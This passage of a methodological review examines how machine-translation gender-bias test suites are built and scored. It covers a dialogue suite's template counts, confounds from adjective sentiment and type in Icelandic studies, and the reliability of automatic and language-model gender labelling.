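Even those sentences may not be strict minimal pairs. The 2024 paper describes drawing four adjectives for each base template, and it counts the "he" and "they" versions of a scene as separate base templates. If the adjectives were drawn separately for each version, the two versions contain different adjectives and can be compared only as groups. The 2025 paper describes the inputs in each pair as identical apart from whether the gender is known, which would require both to have the same adjectives.

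The second template in this family is a conversation in which two characters describe themselves and each other. A text could read: The pretty nurse smiled. "I think I'm stubborn and you're polite," they said. The strong doctor laughed back. "No, you're polite, but I'm stubborn," they replied. Both characters are "they", so every adjective is ambiguous.

In this example each adjective describes both characters in turn, so the nurse is stubborn first and then the doctor is. If a system makes "stubborn" feminine for the nurse and masculine for the doctor, the word's associations cannot explain the difference. Dawkins and colleagues used four patterns of repetition: both adjectives repeat, only one repeats (two patterns), or all four are different. Combining 22 pairs, two orders, four patterns and five sets of adjectives gives 880 conversations. Each has four adjectives, so the template contributes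 3,520 adjectives.

### Conversations without stereotypes

The largest family has no occupations or stereotyped adverbs. Its characters are "the man", "the woman" and "I", and it tests how well a system keeps track of who is describing whom.

In one of its templates, all the adjectives describe the same person. For example, both adjectives describe the woman in this text: *The man smiled. "I think you're patient," he said. She laughed back. "No, I'm clever," she replied.* Replacing "she" with "I" throughout makes the adjectives describe someone whose gender is unknown. Swapping "I'm" and "you're" in this second version makes the gender determined again, because the adjectives then describe the man.

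The version that states both genders has four combinations of man and woman, two choices of pronoun in the quotation, and an optional phrase that repeats the first adjective ("you're not patient, but"). That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 base templates, and 60 sets of adjectives for each make 960 texts. The 2024 paper prints the product with an extra 2, as 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 60, which would be 1,920. The total of 960 must be right, since it agrees with the 16 base templates and the adjective count in the 2025 paper. Half of the texts have two adjectives and half have three, which makes 480 × 2 + 480 × 3 = 2,400 adjectives.

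The version with "I" also has 960 texts and 2,400 adjectives. Half of the adjectives describe the narrator and are ambiguous, and half describe the man or woman and are determined. This is the best-matched comparison in the suite because the two kinds of text differ only in whether the stated gender belongs to the person described. Each text states exactly one gender, and the described person speaks first in half of the texts of each kind.

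In the other template of this family, each speaker describes both people, as the nurse and the doctor do. Four combinations of gender, four patterns of repetition and 60 sets of adjectives make 960 texts. Each text has four adjectives, for a total of 3,840. All the adjectives are determined when both characters' genders are stated. When one character is "I", half of the adjectives (1,920) are determined and half are ambiguous, and every text contains both kinds.

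Some of the determined texts are hard because the information comes late. In the conversation about patience, a system has to choose the form of "patient" before it reaches "She laughed back". Others depend on the reader's sense of how dialogue works. If both speakers are men, the text continues "He laughed back", and a reader infers from "back" and "No" that "He" is a second man, although the grammar also allows "He" to be the first speaker. A system that takes "He" to be the first speaker has no information about the listener's gender, so its error would come from misreading the dialogue, not necessarily from a preference about gender.

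### How the counts add up

| Template | Texts | Determined adjectives | Ambiguous adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of speaking | 910 | 0 | 910 |
| Stereotyped characters, one speaker | 1,056 | 352 | 704 |
| Stereotyped characters, conversation | 880 | 0 | 3,520 |
| One person described, both genders stated | 960 | 2,400 | 0 |
| One person described, one gender stated | 960 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
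| Both people described, both genders stated | 960 | 3,840 | 0 |
| Both people described, one gender stated | 960 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| Total | 6,686 | 9,712 | 8,254 |

The ambiguous and determined cases together make up the 17,966 adjectives that Dawkins and colleagues reported in 2025. The split is fairly even overall, but most of the determined cases come from the templates without stereotypes. Only 352 of the 5,486 adjectives in the two stereotype families, about 6%, are determined. Any conclusion from this suite about stereotypes overriding a stated gender depends on those 352, and only 176 of them are anti-stereotypical.

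The 17,966 adjectives refer to only 9,486 people, because many texts describe the same person two or three times. This means the adjectives are also not all separate decisions. A system that has made the nurse feminine once is likely to do so again later in the text. In Czech, it may even have chosen a gender before the first adjective, because past-tense verbs mark gender too. "I smiled" is "usmál jsem se" for a man and "usmála jsem se" for a woman.

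### Why a suite needs both kinds

Ambiguous cases show which gender a system tends to choose when the text doesn't specify one. *ConGA* (2026), a framework for labelling gender in translation data, describes such cases as compelling a model to "make a choice", and reports that both of the models it tested mostly chose the masculine. It attributes this to the models making too little use of contextual cues in the English. But ambiguous cases cannot establish that, because they contain no cue that would settle the gender, so a system that always follows a stated "she" and one that never does could translate them identically.

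Determined cases can distinguish those two systems. *MT-GenEval* (2022), a test set for gender accuracy, contains only determined cases, so, like SimpleGEN, it doesn't measure what systems do when gender is ambiguous.

If a suite has both ambiguous and determined cases, it also matters whether the same cue appears in both. WiBeMT, the test set by Troles and Schmid, has both kinds, but its verb sentences are all ambiguous, so researchers can't use them to test whether a verb that shifts a system's guess would also override a pronoun. In the dialogue suite, "pretty nurse" appears with "he", "she" and "they", so researchers can compare how a system translates the same description in ambiguous and determined cases.

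Good results on determined cases do not guarantee good behaviour on ambiguous ones. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, tested this using WinoMT sentences with "she", "he" or "they", as in "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", and treated the "they" versions as ambiguous. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence to measure the system's uncertainty as well as its most likely output.

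They measured uncertainty with entropy. In the version that looks only at gender, entropy is zero if all 128 translations give the mechanic the same gender, and reaches its maximum (1 bit) if half are masculine and half feminine. They then compared the entropy H of the determined and ambiguous versions:

ΔH = (H_determined − H_ambiguous) / ½(H_determined + H_ambiguous)

A good system should be more uncertain when the gender is ambiguous, so ΔH, the entropy in the determined case minus the entropy in the ambiguous case, should be negative. Suppose that a system makes the mechanic feminine in 70% of its translations when the source has "she", and masculine in 90% when the source has "they". The entropies are 0.88 and 0.47 bits, so ΔH is about +0.41. The system usually gets the gender right when the source has "she", but it is more certain of the gender when the source doesn't specify it.

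Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested OPUS-MT and M2M-100 on translation into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. Systems with high accuracy on determined sentences did not necessarily show the expected uncertainty on ambiguous ones. A method for reducing bias in OPUS-MT also affected the two kinds of sentence independently, so a developer who checked only one kind could miss its effect on the other.

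The dialogue suite cannot measure uncertainty this way because its providers received only one translation of each text from each system, so they had to use percentages across many texts instead. If 70% of a system's adjectives are masculine, the system may have slightly favoured the masculine for every adjective, or it may have almost entirely favoured the masculine for some and the feminine for others.

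### "I" and "you" compared with "they"

The English pronouns "I" and "you" have the same form for every gender, so a writer who uses them can leave gender open without trying to. Dawkins and colleagues call this ambiguity by omission. They call singular "they" active ambiguity, because a writer who uses it has usually chosen not to write "he" or "she".

A few of the translation systems that Dawkins and colleagues tested used more neutral wording after "they", but none did so to any significant extent after "I" or "you". The pronoun may explain this difference, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled because the "they" sentences come from scenes with stereotyped characters, while the "I" and "you" sentences come from conversations without such characters.

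*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025), an English-to-French test set with 62 occupations, treats "they" as unambiguous. For each occupation, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre wrote 13 French sentences, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive form, and then translated the resulting 2,418 entries (62 × 13 × 3) into English. A sentence about a dietitian and "their patients" is labelled "inclusive", and the expected French is "diététicien.ne", which combines the masculine and feminine endings. A sentence that mentions an engineer but has no pronoun is ambiguous, so any of the three forms is valid.

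The disagreement affects what counts as an error. If a system translates the dietitian as "diététicien", the masculine form, Jourdan and colleagues count an error, whereas Dawkins and colleagues would count one more masculine choice in an ambiguous setting. In the dialogue suite, 3,696 ambiguous adjectives describe a person whom the narration calls "they". These would all be determined under the *FairTranslate* labels, reducing the number of ambiguous adjectives from 8,254 to 4,558.

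English speakers commonly use "they" both for people who have it as their own pronoun and for people whose gender is unknown. An isolated scene about a nurse does not show which is meant, so calling it ambiguous seems reasonable. But the suite then has no determined cases about non-binary people, and Dawkins and colleagues name the focus on men and women as its main limitation. A system may also misread "they" as plural, which Jourdan and colleagues list as a typical translation error. In the dialogue suite, "I'm" inside the quotation makes it fairly clear that one person is speaking, but a system could still translate "they said" as if a group had spoken.

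### What the design ties together

A template may not separate all the possible causes of a gendered translation. In the dialogue suite, a character's adjective and occupation always have the same gender stereotype. There is a "pretty nurse" and a "strong doctor", but no "strong nurse", "pretty doctor" or plain "nurse". If a system translates "pretty nurse" as feminine, the cause could be "pretty", "nurse" or the combination. WiBeMT avoids this problem by putting both masculine and feminine adjectives before every occupation.

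Adding a mismatched adjective for each speaker would only double the single-speaker template, to 2,112 sentences. The size limit probably didn't prevent this, since WMT (2024) allowed 100,000 sentences per language pair across all the test sets, and the whole dialogue suite has 6,686 short texts.

The character family also has no baseline, because no scene has a neutral character such as "the person". In the manner family, the sentences without an adverb serve as the baseline. If the results for the two stereotypes in the character family differ by 30 points, the difference could come entirely from the female stereotype, or each stereotype could have shifted the translations 15 points in its own direction.

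Another problem is that every scene pairs a stereotypically male role with a stereotypically female one, so a nurse never talks to a secretary, nor a doctor to an engineer. A system that tends to translate conversations as being between a man and a woman might make the engineer a man and then make the nurse a woman, even if it associates no gender with "nurse". Dawkins and colleagues found this tendency in some systems when the conversations contained no stereotypes. Scenes with two nurses or two engineers would show how much of the apparent stereotype effect comes from pairing opposite stereotypes.

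The manner family uses only six of the 29 adverbs in the suite's vocabulary, three for each gender. Dawkins and colleagues' two papers give examples such as "suavely", "brusquely" and "debonairly" for men and "gently" and "demurely" for women. If "debonairly" alone changed a system's choices by 30 points and the other two masculine adverbs had no effect, the average for the three would still be 10 points. Using 130 adjectives does not solve this problem, because it only makes the estimate for the same six adverbs more precise. Testing all 29 adverbs and a baseline would have required 130 × 30 = 3,900 sentences.

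The choice of words also affects what the result means. "Suave" and "debonair" describe men so often that they come close to stating a gender, while "gently" and "brusquely" are commonly used to describe anyone's speech. If "debonairly" changes the gender in a translation, the system may have learned how English speakers use the word, whereas a change caused by "gently" more likely reflects a learned idea about how men and women behave. An average over three adverbs does not separate these two explanations.

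A text is determined only for a system that reads all of it. Of the 28 systems in the 2024 shared task whose developers described their approach, 17 translated whole paragraphs or combined paragraphs with single sentences. A system that works one sentence at a time would translate "I think you're patient," he said without any information about the listener, even though "She laughed back" follows immediately. It would also translate the nurse's words without the sentence "The pretty nurse smiled", leaving only the description of the tough engineer. A low score on determined cases may therefore reflect missing context, and a small stereotype effect may occur only because the system never received the stereotypical description.

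## Why must adjectives be balanced by sentiment and type?

The adjectives in a template can also distort a result. A system may tend to make "pretty" feminine and "clever" masculine regardless of who is speaking, so two groups of sentences with different adjectives can give different results even if the cue under test has no effect. The two properties that matter most are sentiment (whether the adjective is positive, negative or neutral about the person) and type (whether it describes character, like "clever", or appearance, like "pretty"). Much of the evidence that they matter comes from a study of translation into Icelandic.

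### The Icelandic study

*Mean Machine Translations* (Sólmundsdóttir, Guðmundsdóttir and colleagues, 2022) tested translations into Icelandic of English sentences of the form "I am A", which differ only in the adjective. The English doesn't show the speaker's gender, but the Icelandic does: "I am strong" becomes "Ég er sterkur" for a man and "Ég er sterk" for a woman. The list had 321 adjectives, 256 about character and 65 about appearance, each labelled positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ran the sentences through Google Translate in March 2020, March 2021 and October 2021. In October 2021 they also tested Vélþýðing.is, a system that the company Miðeind was developing for Icelandic.

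Google Translate tended to translate positive character words such as "strong" and "clever" as masculine and negative ones such as "weak" and "stupid" as feminine. The difference was largest in March 2020, when 60% of the masculine character words were positive and 60% of the feminine ones were negative. The percentages changed in later runs, but the direction stayed the same.

For appearance words, the pattern reversed. "Pretty" and "gorgeous" tended to become feminine, and "ugly" and "nasty" masculine. This result was less stable. It almost disappeared in March 2021 and returned, weaker, that October. Vélþýðing.is had about the same mix of positive and negative character words in both genders. For appearance words, it showed a small difference in the same direction as Google Translate.

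### What the percentages leave out

The Icelandic percentages describe the mix of words within each gender. They do not show how often a negative word becomes feminine, because the mix also depends on how many negative words the list has. Suppose a list has 60 negative and 40 positive words, and a system translates 30% of each kind as feminine. The feminine translations will then include 18 negative and 12 positive words, so 60% of them are negative even though sentiment has no effect.

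In that example, 60% of the masculine words would also be negative, so comparing the two genders would reveal the problem. The Icelandic results pass this check for character words, because the mix of positive and negative words differed greatly between the genders. But the check doesn't measure the size of the effect.

An earlier article about the same project makes it possible to estimate the size. Sólmundsdóttir, Guðmundsdóttir and colleagues (2021), in *Vondar vélþýðingar*, give counts for the spring 2020 run: 156 masculine and 65 feminine character words, and 31 masculine and 15 feminine appearance words. Together with the percentages in the article, these give roughly the following numbers (leaving out neutral words):

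| Adjectives | Masculine | Feminine | Share feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, character | 92 | 15 | 14% |
| Negative, character | 50 | 39 | 44% |
| Positive, appearance | 7 | 10 | 59% |
| Negative, appearance | 15 | 5 | 25% |

Negative character words were about three times as likely as positive ones to become feminine, but more of them still came out masculine than feminine. The 2022 paper's description of such words as "more likely to appear in the feminine form" is therefore true of the 2020 run only in comparison with positive words. The appearance figures are less certain because they rest on 37 words. If three of the ten positive appearance words that came out feminine had been masculine, the feminine rate for positive appearance words would have been 41%.

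An apparent effect of sentiment may also reflect a narrower stereotype of women as emotional. The negative adjectives translated as feminine in the Icelandic study included "depressed", "annoyed" and "insecure", which this stereotype would explain without a general link between feminine forms and negative sentiment. The study did not label its adjectives by stereotype, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

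A second experiment in the 2021 article gives some reason to favour the narrower one. The researchers translated "I am good at ..." with 21 household activities, such as sewing, and 15 activities from trades, such as woodworking. "Good" was feminine in 18 of the household sentences and masculine in 12 of the trade sentences. When they added "not", it became masculine in every sentence. If negative descriptions in general attracted the feminine, sentences like "I am not good at sewing" should not have become masculine. The system may have learned a masculine phrase for "not good at", but that would also be an effect of wording rather than sentiment.

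### A gap that comes only from adjective type

Sentiment and type are confounds when they vary with the stereotype under test. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a system translates 50% of appearance adjectives and 10% of character adjectives as feminine, and stereotypes have no further effect. A researcher tests 100 adjectives with a female stereotype and 100 with a male stereotype. Many stereotypes about women are about looks, so 80 adjectives on the female list describe appearance, compared with 20 on the male list.

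| List | Feminine appearance words | Feminine character words | Total feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female stereotype | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42% |
| Male stereotype | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18% |

The raw gap is 24 points, and all of it comes from adjective type. If each list had 50 words of each type, both would come out 30% feminine. Any other mix would also close the gap, as long as it was the same in both lists. With 80% appearance words in each, for example, both rates would be 42%.

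The link between women and appearance is arguably a stereotype too. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues interpret their results this way, noting that public discussion of women focuses on their looks. On that view, balancing the lists removes part of what a researcher wants to find. But a 24-point gap would still be misleading if the researcher presented it as the effect of the particular words on the female list, because any other appearance words would have produced the same result. A balanced comparison tests only whether a word's stereotype matters beyond the kind of word it is. Researchers can separately report whether appearance words in general lean feminine.

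### Two effects that cancel out

A confound can also hide an effect. Suppose that a system has these feminine rates, and that the list has the same number of words in each of the four groups:

| Sentiment | Character | Appearance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Negative | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Sentiment changes the rate by 20 points for both types of adjective, but in opposite directions, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that it has no effect. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one property depends on another.

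The average also depends on the mix of adjective types in the list. If 80% of the words describe character, about the share in the Icelandic study, the feminine rates are 28% for positive words and 40% for negative ones. If 80% describe appearance, the rates are 52% and 40%. Two researchers could therefore test the same system with different lists and reach opposite conclusions about sentiment.

Something similar happened in the spring 2020 data. When both types were combined, about 20% of positive words and 40% of negative words were translated as feminine. This apparently strong link between feminine forms and negative words arose largely because character words made up most of the total. When the two types are weighted equally, the rates are 36% and 34%. Type also seems unimportant when sentiment is ignored, since 29% of gendered character words and 33% of gendered appearance words were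 feminine. The effects of both properties are visible only when the rates are calculated separately for the four combinations of sentiment and type.

### How to balance the words

One solution is to use a balanced subset. The researcher groups the adjectives by sentiment and type, then drops words from the larger groups until every stereotype has the same mix. The combinations of sentiment and type must be balanced, not just each property separately. For example, a female-stereotyped list might be half positive appearance words and half negative character words, while a male-stereotyped list is half negative appearance words and half positive character words. Each list is 50% positive and 50% about appearance, so they look balanced. But with the rates in the last table, the female list would come out 50% feminine and the male list 30%, even with no stereotype effect.

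Balanced subsets discard data because the smallest group limits the size of the others. In the Icelandic run, only 17 positive appearance words had a gendered translation, so a subset with 17 words in each of the four groups would use 68 of the 233 positive and negative words available. The researcher can instead keep every word, calculate a rate for each group and give the rates equal weight, as in the 36% and 34% above. However, a rate based on 17 words then counts as much as one based on 107.

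Another method is to pair every occupation with every adjective. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) combines 30 occupations with 15 adjectives to make 450 sentences, such as "The clever assistant finished the work." Ten of the occupations are female-dominated, ten male-dominated and ten relatively neutral, and the adjectives are split the same way by gender association. Every occupation appears with the same adjectives, so differences between occupations cannot come from the adjective mix.

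The researchers translated the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch with four systems. They left Dutch out of the adjective analysis because most of the Dutch translations were neutral. In the other three languages, 87% to 93% of the sentences with male-dominated or neutral occupations came out masculine, whatever the type of adjective. Results varied more for the female-dominated occupations, where adding "pleasant" or "shy", both from the feminine list, made a masculine translation less likely.

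Crossing adjectives with occupations does not balance the adjectives by sentiment or type. *GENDEROUS* has five adjectives per gender association, too few to separate the effect of association from those of sentiment and type. Three stereotype labels, three sentiments and two types make 18 combinations, so even ten adjectives for each would require 180. Some combinations are also hard to fill. For example, English has few negative appearance words with a clear male stereotype, and using rare words could introduce another confound.

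When the cue is outside the adjective, the strongest method is to use the same adjectives in every condition. The dialogue suite does this with 130 adjectives in its "suavely" and "gently" sentences. Each condition then has the same mix of sentiment and type, and the same unlabelled properties, such as word frequency. The "good at" experiment did the same with a single adjective.

Even then, the average effect depends on the choice of words. If "gently" adds 30 points to the feminine rate for appearance words and 10 points for character words, the average is 20 points for an even mix and 14 points for a list that is 80% character words. Reporting the effect separately for each type would avoid the problem.

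If a suite draws adjectives at random for each condition, the conditions will have similar but not identical mixes of adjectives. Suppose two conditions have 176 adjectives each, drawn from a list that is half appearance words. The share of appearance words will typically differ by about 5 points. If the two types of adjective have feminine rates of 50% and 10%, that difference changes the gap between the conditions by about 2 points, which is a problem only if the stereotype effect is small.

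The last method is regression, which adjusts for unequal mixes during the analysis. The researcher fits a formula that predicts whether a translation is feminine from several properties at once, then uses it to estimate what each property adds when the others stay the same. In the invented example with the 24-point gap, a regression that included adjective type would attribute the gap to type, which is possible only because each list had some words of both types. If every female-stereotyped word described appearance and every male-stereotyped word described character, regression could not separate the effect of stereotype from the effect of type.

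A regression also adjusts only for the terms the researcher includes. To detect two effects that cancel out, it needs an interaction term, which lets the effect of sentiment differ between character and appearance words. Without that term, it estimates one sentiment effect for all adjectives.

### The 350 adjectives in the dialogue suite

Dawkins and colleagues labelled each of the suite's 350 adjectives by stereotype (masculine, feminine or neutral), sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and type (character or appearance). They cite the Icelandic study as evidence that these properties influence the gender a system uses in its translations.

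The researchers report the share of masculine translations and the accuracy on subsets balanced by sentiment and type. Because these subsets exclude adjectives with a gender stereotype, a difference in results between "suavely" and "gently" is easier to attribute to the adverb. However, the results apply only to adjectives without a stereotype, and "gently" might have a different effect when the speaker says "I think I'm pretty". It is also unclear from the description whether the researchers balanced every combination of sentiment and type or only each property separately.

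The published regressions include the adjective's stereotype, sentiment and type alongside the cue in the narration. None lists an interaction between sentiment and type, so they cannot show whether the Icelandic reversal also occurs in the 2024 systems. In scenes with stereotyped characters, negative adjectives made feminine forms more likely in Icelandic and less likely in Czech for all three systems reported. The languages may differ, or each estimate of the sentiment effect may be an average of opposite effects for the two adjective types.

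This omission probably matters little for the adverb results, because each adverb appears with the same adjectives, but it matters more for claims about sentiment itself. Dawkins and colleagues released the adjective labels and the annotated translations, so other researchers could add the missing term without running the systems again.

### Balancing one property but not the other

*The GenderQueer Test Suite* (Friðriksdóttir, 2024), from the same 2024 conference, also examined sentiment. It tested 17 English-to-Icelandic systems on 331 short texts that state the gender of the people they describe, some of whom are non-binary. In one text, a woman says that her friends are men, then gives the whole group's age ("We are 25 years old") and calls the friends tall. A system has to make "tall" masculine because it describes only the friends, and "old" neuter because it describes a mixed group.

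The suite scores 306 adjectives, and sentiment is nearly balanced within each gender:

| Correct form | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 24 | 25 | 22 | 71 |
| Masculine | 24 | 25 | 22 | 71 |
| Neuter | 54 | 52 | 58 | 164 |

Friðriksdóttir expected that a biased system might translate adjectives for one gender correctly only when they had a certain sentiment. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.3% for TSU-HITs to 88.9% for Claude-3.5, and many systems did worst on feminine forms. Most of the correct feminine adjectives were positive, while most of the correct masculine ones were negative or neutral. The suite has almost equal numbers of positive and negative words for each gender, so the mix of words cannot explain this difference, though it might have explained such a difference in the Icelandic study.

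The GenderQueer result is the opposite of what Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues found for character words, but it matches their result for appearance words. The GenderQueer suite contains both kinds, including "smart", "funny", "tall" and "short", but does not report their results separately. If it has many appearance words, the two studies may agree. If most of its words describe character, either the studies conflict or the newer systems behave differently from how Google Translate did in 2020.

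Sentiment also varies with the structure of some texts. Twelve texts follow the pattern "Mary and I are smart but John and Sophia are dumb". The positive word describes a group that includes the speaker, while the negative word describes two people identified only by name. A system may track one group less accurately than the other, which would look like an effect of sentiment. These texts contain only 36 of the 306 adjectives, so they cannot explain the whole pattern, but swapping "smart" and "dumb" in half of them would have removed the problem. There are also only 24 positive feminine adjectives, so each error lowers accuracy on them by about 4 points.

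### Where the labels come from

To balance a list of adjectives, a researcher first has to decide which words carry a stereotype. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* used a survey in which Turkish students had named adjectives that describe men and women, and removed words that state a gender outright, which left 97. These associations come from one group of students, and students elsewhere might name other words.

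Removing words that state a gender is a useful precaution. The Icelandic study's list includes "masculine", "feminine" and "lesbian". A system that translates "I am lesbian" with a feminine form is probably using the word's meaning rather than a stereotype.

Researchers often use job statistics to label occupations. Hackenbuchner and colleagues took their 30 occupations from US labour statistics and confirmed that the figures for 2024 still supported the labels. Statistics are objective and easy to update, but people's ideas about a job may not match who does it. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences about occupations into English. They compared the translations with job statistics from the countries of both languages and with a Hungarian survey on whether people see certain jobs as feminine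 or masculine. The translations were closer to the survey. If half of the people in a job are women but most people think of it as a man's job, a label based on statistics would be "neutral", and a test could miss the stereotype.

There are no such statistics for adjectives, so researchers often use word embeddings, as Troles and Schmid did for WiBeMT. Hackenbuchner and colleagues chose their adjectives from an earlier study of embeddings. Embeddings can score thousands of words without a survey, but they measure which words occur in similar contexts, whatever the reason. If people write about women's looks more than men's, appearance words will get feminine scores, and a list chosen by those scores will mix up stereotype and type. Translation systems also learn from text, so their choices may match the embedding scores only because both reflect the same writing habits.

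A researcher can also start from a list unrelated to gender. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) took the 1,000 most frequent adjectives in a large collection of American English and kept a selection of those that could describe a person. This makes it harder to favour words that confirm a theory, but it doesn't balance sentiment or type.

The Icelandic researchers collected their adjectives by brainstorming. A reviewer of the 2021 article suggested using an existing database of Icelandic word relations instead, which the researchers agreed to consider for later work. They also judged the sentiment of each word themselves and acknowledge that other people might disagree. The boundary between character and appearance can be unclear too. Their published lists have "elderly" and "tough" under both headings, and "brawny" under character but "muscular"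 under appearance. To reduce this problem, several people could label the words independently, before anyone sees the translations, and leave out the words on which they disagree.

### How discarded words undo the balance

A list that is balanced in English may not stay balanced after translation, because some of the translations are unusable. The Icelandic researchers tried 446 words and discarded 103. In 64 cases the translation was wrong or poor, or had changed the sentence too much. Another 22 adjectives had the same form in the masculine and feminine, 15 did not change form at all, and two came out neuter.

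The losses were uneven. The 2021 article has 262 character words and 67 appearance words, but its counts of masculine and feminine translations cover only 221 and 46 of them. That is a loss of 16% for character words and 31% for appearance words. (The article's totals do not match exactly, so these figures are approximate.)

Such losses can create a false stereotype effect. Suppose that a female-stereotyped and a male-stereotyped list each have 50 appearance words and 50 character words, and that the feminine rates are again 50% for appearance words and 10% for character words. In translation, the female list loses 10 appearance words and 30 character words, while the male list loses 30 appearance words and 10 character words. The feminine rate is now 37% (22 of 60) for the female list and 23% (14 of 60) for the male list, a gap of 13 points caused entirely by the lost words.

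The problem is likely to be greater in some languages than in others. In their 2025 paper on the dialogue suite, Dawkins and colleagues found that when the source stated the gender, an average of 39% of Spanish translations were gender-neutral, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic. At those rates, a set of 130 adjectives would leave about 79 gendered translations in Spanish and 105 each in Czech and Icelandic. Systems also translate the same word differently. The neutral share in Icelandic ranged from 13% to 36% across systems, so two systems given identical sentences may be scored on different adjectives.

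Using the same adjectives in every condition offers some protection. Dawkins and colleagues found that stereotyped adverbs changed the balance between masculine and feminine forms but hardly affected the share of neutral translations. With ONLINE-W, an anonymised commercial system, 36% of the Spanish translations were neutral whether the sentence had no adverb, a masculine adverb or a feminine one. This suggests that mostly the same adjectives drop out each time, although equal percentages do not prove it. A stricter analysis would keep only the adjectives that had a gendered translation in every condition, then check their mix of sentiment and type.

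Mistranslations can distort a result even if they stay in the data. *GENDEROUS* includes "stable" as an adjective with a masculine association, but for the female-dominated occupations it was the least likely of the 15 adjectives to produce a masculine translation, probably because systems often translated it as a building for horses. One Greek translation turned a stable nutritionist into "the nutritionist of the stable". The regression predicted whether a translation was masculine, so errors like this counted as "not masculine" and made the word's masculine association look weaker than it was.

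A reasonable translation can also change the adjective's type. Dawkins and colleagues report that "thick" became "dumb" in the masculine and "fat" in the feminine, and that "modest" became "humble" for men and "covered" for women. In the Icelandic "good at" sentences, feminine translations used "dugleg" (hard-working) instead of the ordinary word for "good". The English labels are the same in both conditions, but the translations describe different qualities. A test that records only whether the adjective is masculine or feminine would miss this, and if both translations were gender-neutral words, it would find no stereotype effect.

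## How is the gender of a translation scored, and what happens to neutral wording?

Researchers have to label the gender of each translation before they can count the masculine and feminine ones. The 2025 paper by Dawkins and colleagues covers 46 combinations of system and language, and the dialogue suite has 17,966 adjectives, so there are more than 800,000 translated adjectives to label. That is too many to do by hand, so researchers write programs that find each translated word and record its gender. Errors in such a program can look like bias in the translation system, or hide it.

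### From a translated word to a label

Dawkins and colleagues label each adjective in up to two passes. If a Czech system translates "courageous" as "statečná", for example, the program extracts the word and looks it up in online dictionaries, which identify it as feminine. The label is neutral if the adjective's masculine and feminine forms are identical, as with "absurdní" (absurd), if the system uses a noun phrase that marks no gender, or if it copies the English word.

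If a word is not in any dictionary, a second pass classifies it by its ending, such as "-o" or "-a" in Spanish. For example, one Icelandic translation of "victorious" was "víktur", which is probably an invention based on the English word. The program labels it masculine because its ending is clearly masculine. The few words with neither a dictionary entry nor a recognisable ending stay unclassified.

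The dictionaries come first because a word's ending doesn't always show its gender. Spanish "rosa" (pink) describes both men and women, but a program that checked only endings would count it as feminine because it ends in "-a".

The gender label is based only on the adjective. Czech past-tense verbs also mark gender, so a translation labeled neutral can still contain a gendered verb. The share of Czech translations labeled neutral may therefore be far higher than the share that avoid gender entirely.

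### Word alignment and a tagger

WinoMT, the test set with two occupations and a pronoun, scores gender in many languages without a dictionary search. A program called fast_align estimates which words correspond in the source and the translation, linking "nurse" to a word in the Italian sentence. The language-analysis library spaCy then classifies that word's grammatical gender as male, female or unknown. If fast_align picks the wrong word or spaCy misclassifies the right one, the label will be wrong even though the translation may be correct.

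In *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (2026) measured how often translations leave gender unmarked. They had Llama 2 and TowerInstruct each translate 500 WinoMT sentences into Italian. A linguist then labelled the 1,000 translations by looking only at the occupation noun and its article. About 12% of Llama 2's nouns and 11% of TowerInstruct's showed no gender. For example, "l'assistente" (the assistant) can be a man or a woman.

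They then compared the linguist's labels with labels from the WinoMT programs and from Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Qwen3-8B received either instructions alone or instructions with three example phrases for each label. In the table, F1 is the same combination of two percentages that WinoMT uses for its gender gap, calculated for the label "unknown".

| Labelling method | Accuracy on Llama 2 | Accuracy on TowerInstruct | F1 for "unknown", Llama 2 | F1 for "unknown", TowerInstruct |
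|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT programs | 92% | 88% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 90% | 91% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, with examples | 92% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a labeller that never used "unknown" but labelled everything else correctly would score 88% on Llama 2 and 89% on TowerInstruct.

The WinoMT programs labeled about 17 of Llama 2's nouns and 35 of TowerInstruct's as "unknown" even though their gender was visible. The published scores imply that these errors made up around 30% of the "unknown" labels for Llama 2 and 45% for TowerInstruct. The label therefore covers both nouns that have the same form for both genders and nouns whose gender the programs failed to detect.

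WinoMT counts every "unknown" as a translation error. If 12% of a system's nouns show no gender, its accuracy cannot exceed 88% even with perfect labelling, although a noun such as "l'assistente" is a good translation for a woman or a man. The programs' failures also affect comparisons between systems. They lost 7% of TowerInstruct's translations but only 3.4% of Llama 2's, which could lower TowerInstruct's accuracy by up to 3.6 points relative to Llama 2's.

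### Language models as annotators

Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake. With instructions alone, it assigned a gender to about 44 of the 60 Llama 2 nouns that had none. In one case it labelled "l'assistente" feminine on the grounds that "l'" stands for the feminine article "la", though "l'" can also stand for a masculine article. Adding examples corrected that label. But in another sentence, with the examples added, the model changed its label for the same phrase from a correct "unknown" to feminine, on the grounds that nouns in "-e" are typically feminine.

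These errors raised the number of nouns labeled masculine by about 7% and the number labeled feminine by about 18%. The percentage increase was larger for feminine nouns because there were so few of them. A researcher who used the model's labels would have overestimated how many feminine translations Llama 2 produced.

The *GENDEROUS* researchers ran a similar check with GPT-4o. Hackenbuchner and colleagues had labelled every translation by hand as female, male, neutral or error, and they asked GPT-4o to assign the same four labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

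κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

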